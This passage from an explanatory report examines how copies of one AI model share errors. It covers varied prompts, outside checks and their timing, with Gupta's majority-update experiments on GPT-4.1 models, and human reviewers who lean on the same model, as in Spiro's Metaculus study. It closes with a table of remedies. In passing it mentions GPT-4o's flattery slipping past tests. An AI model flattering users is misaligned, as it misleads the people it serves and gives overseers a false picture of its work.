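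Varied prompts help when the copies need to find different things. Anthropic's research copies had more varied ideas and made much more progress when each began with its own vague suggestion. The same should work for reviewers if one is told to check security, another cost and a third what happens on the tenth use. Such a prompt can direct a copy's attention to a fault it can recognise. A prompt that makes one copy responsible for the whole result, like the safety lead in the software teams, works similarly.

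### Outside checks

An outside check can catch an error that every available model makes, because its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. In a small example from Liu's work, several models wrote programs for the same tasks, and Liu ran the programs on a shared set of inputs to see whether they behaved alike. When all the programs behaved alike, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time. In the other 4.8% of cases, the tests exposed failures that the programs' agreement had hidden.

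A check covers only what someone thought to check, which is how Claude Code's forgetfulness bug and GPT-4o's flattery both got past their tests. Running a test is still an outside check, but if a copy of the model writes the tests as well as the code, both may have the same blind spot. A model whose code doesn't account for later turns will probably not write a test for them.

Some checks take too many resources to run on everything, so their timing might matter, especially if copies can overwrite a correction. Gupta (2026) studied this in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, using a record with 16 slots, such as 16 agents' notes about whether a warehouse has dispatched an order. At the start, 14 slots held the wrong value. In an ordinary update, a model read three randomly chosen slots and rewrote a fourth. In a check, the program looked up the true value and wrote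 it into one random slot.

If the model always copies the majority of the three, the group tends towards whichever value holds more than half the slots. A few checks can therefore start a recovery that continues without them. After k checks in a row, the expected number of wrong slots is

14 × (15/16)ᵏ,

which falls below eight after nine checks. But stopping there leaves a 48% chance that the wrong value wins in the end, because random updates can easily push a nearly even group back. Gupta calculates that getting this risk down to 5% takes 23 checks. That is more checks than there are slots, because a random check often lands on a slot that is already right.

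Spreading checks out can make them ineffective. In a very large group where each update adopts the majority view of three members, a widespread error can persist indefinitely unless more than one update in nine is a check. With fewer checks, the group undoes corrections about as fast as checks make them.

Gupta then ran the process with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Each run had 128 updates, 12 of which were checks placed at the beginning, at regular intervals or at the end. The table shows the average share of slots that were wrong after the last update, over 18 runs for each combination.

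| Model | Checks first | Checks spread out | Checks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51% | 42% | 31% |

The larger model followed the majority almost perfectly, and its results fit the theory in that early checks did best. But no difference from spreading the checks out was statistically clear for either model. Early checks were also risky. With GPT-4.1 mini, 11 of the 18 runs ended with every slot right and 6 with every slot wrong. Checks at the end look good partly because Gupta measured the result immediately afterwards, before the copies could overwrite the corrections.

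A better-designed system would avoid the timing problem. Checking each slot once would fix all 16, and a program that looked up the true value once could write it to every slot. Gupta recommends finding out whether this is possible before calculating a schedule. For a team of copies, a developer could store verified facts where the copies can read them but not change them, even by majority vote.

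### People who rely on the same model

A human reviewer has different experience from any model and may catch errors that all models share. This advantage shrinks if the reviewer asks a copy of the same model whether the work is correct. Suppose a person working alone would catch 80 of 100 faults in a model's blind spot. If the person instead accepts the model's verdict on half of the 100, they would catch only about 40, even though a person would still have approved all the work.

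In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Spiro first had three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by Kish's formula the three would be worth only 1.2 independent judges.

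The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has a blind spot. Part of the correlation must come from events nobody could have predicted.

To test whether the models influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but they also moved towards the truth as news came in. After accounting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Metaculus forecasters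 are also unusually skilled, and they were far more accurate than the three models. Less experienced people might rely on a model more.

People may share a model's errors without consulting it. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters tended to be too optimistic or pessimistic about the same subjects as the models, perhaps because models learn from what people write. The comparison covered only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions. The result is still a reason to measure what a human reviewer adds instead of assuming that the reviewer helps. A company can plant known faults, have the person record a verdict before seeing the model's, and count how many faults the person catches that the model missed.

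The table lists the main remedies, including some from the earlier experiments.

| Remedy | What it removes | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | Model-specific error | Liu: four models beat 32 answers from one | Leaves shared difficulty, and weak members lower accuracy |
| Different personas | No shared error reliably | Ferreira and colleagues: personas cost small models several points | Same gaps in knowledge |
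| Different prompts or starting points | Overlapping ideas and faults that copies can recognise but overlook | Anthropic's nine research copies | Someone must know where to direct attention |
| Higher or varied temperature | Some scattered errors | Ferreira and colleagues: no measurable gain from varying it | Leaves blind spots |
| Fresh context | Leniency towards the copy's own recent work | Khullar and colleagues: better ratings of bug fixes | Leaves errors that come from the weights |
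| Separate answers and a vote | Conformity | Ferreira and colleagues: voting beat debate by 1 point at the same number of answers | Copies may share the error from the start |
| One copy responsible for the whole | Neglect caused by dividing up the work | The safety leads in Srinivasan's software teams | The model must already have suitable values |
| Outside check | Any error the check covers, including shared difficulty | Liu: tests exposed failures in 4.8% of programs the panel agreed on | Someone must choose the right check |
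| Human reviewer | Errors that people don't share with models | Kohli: ten people worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges, nine models 2.2 to 2.5 | Slow, and less independent if the person consults the same model |
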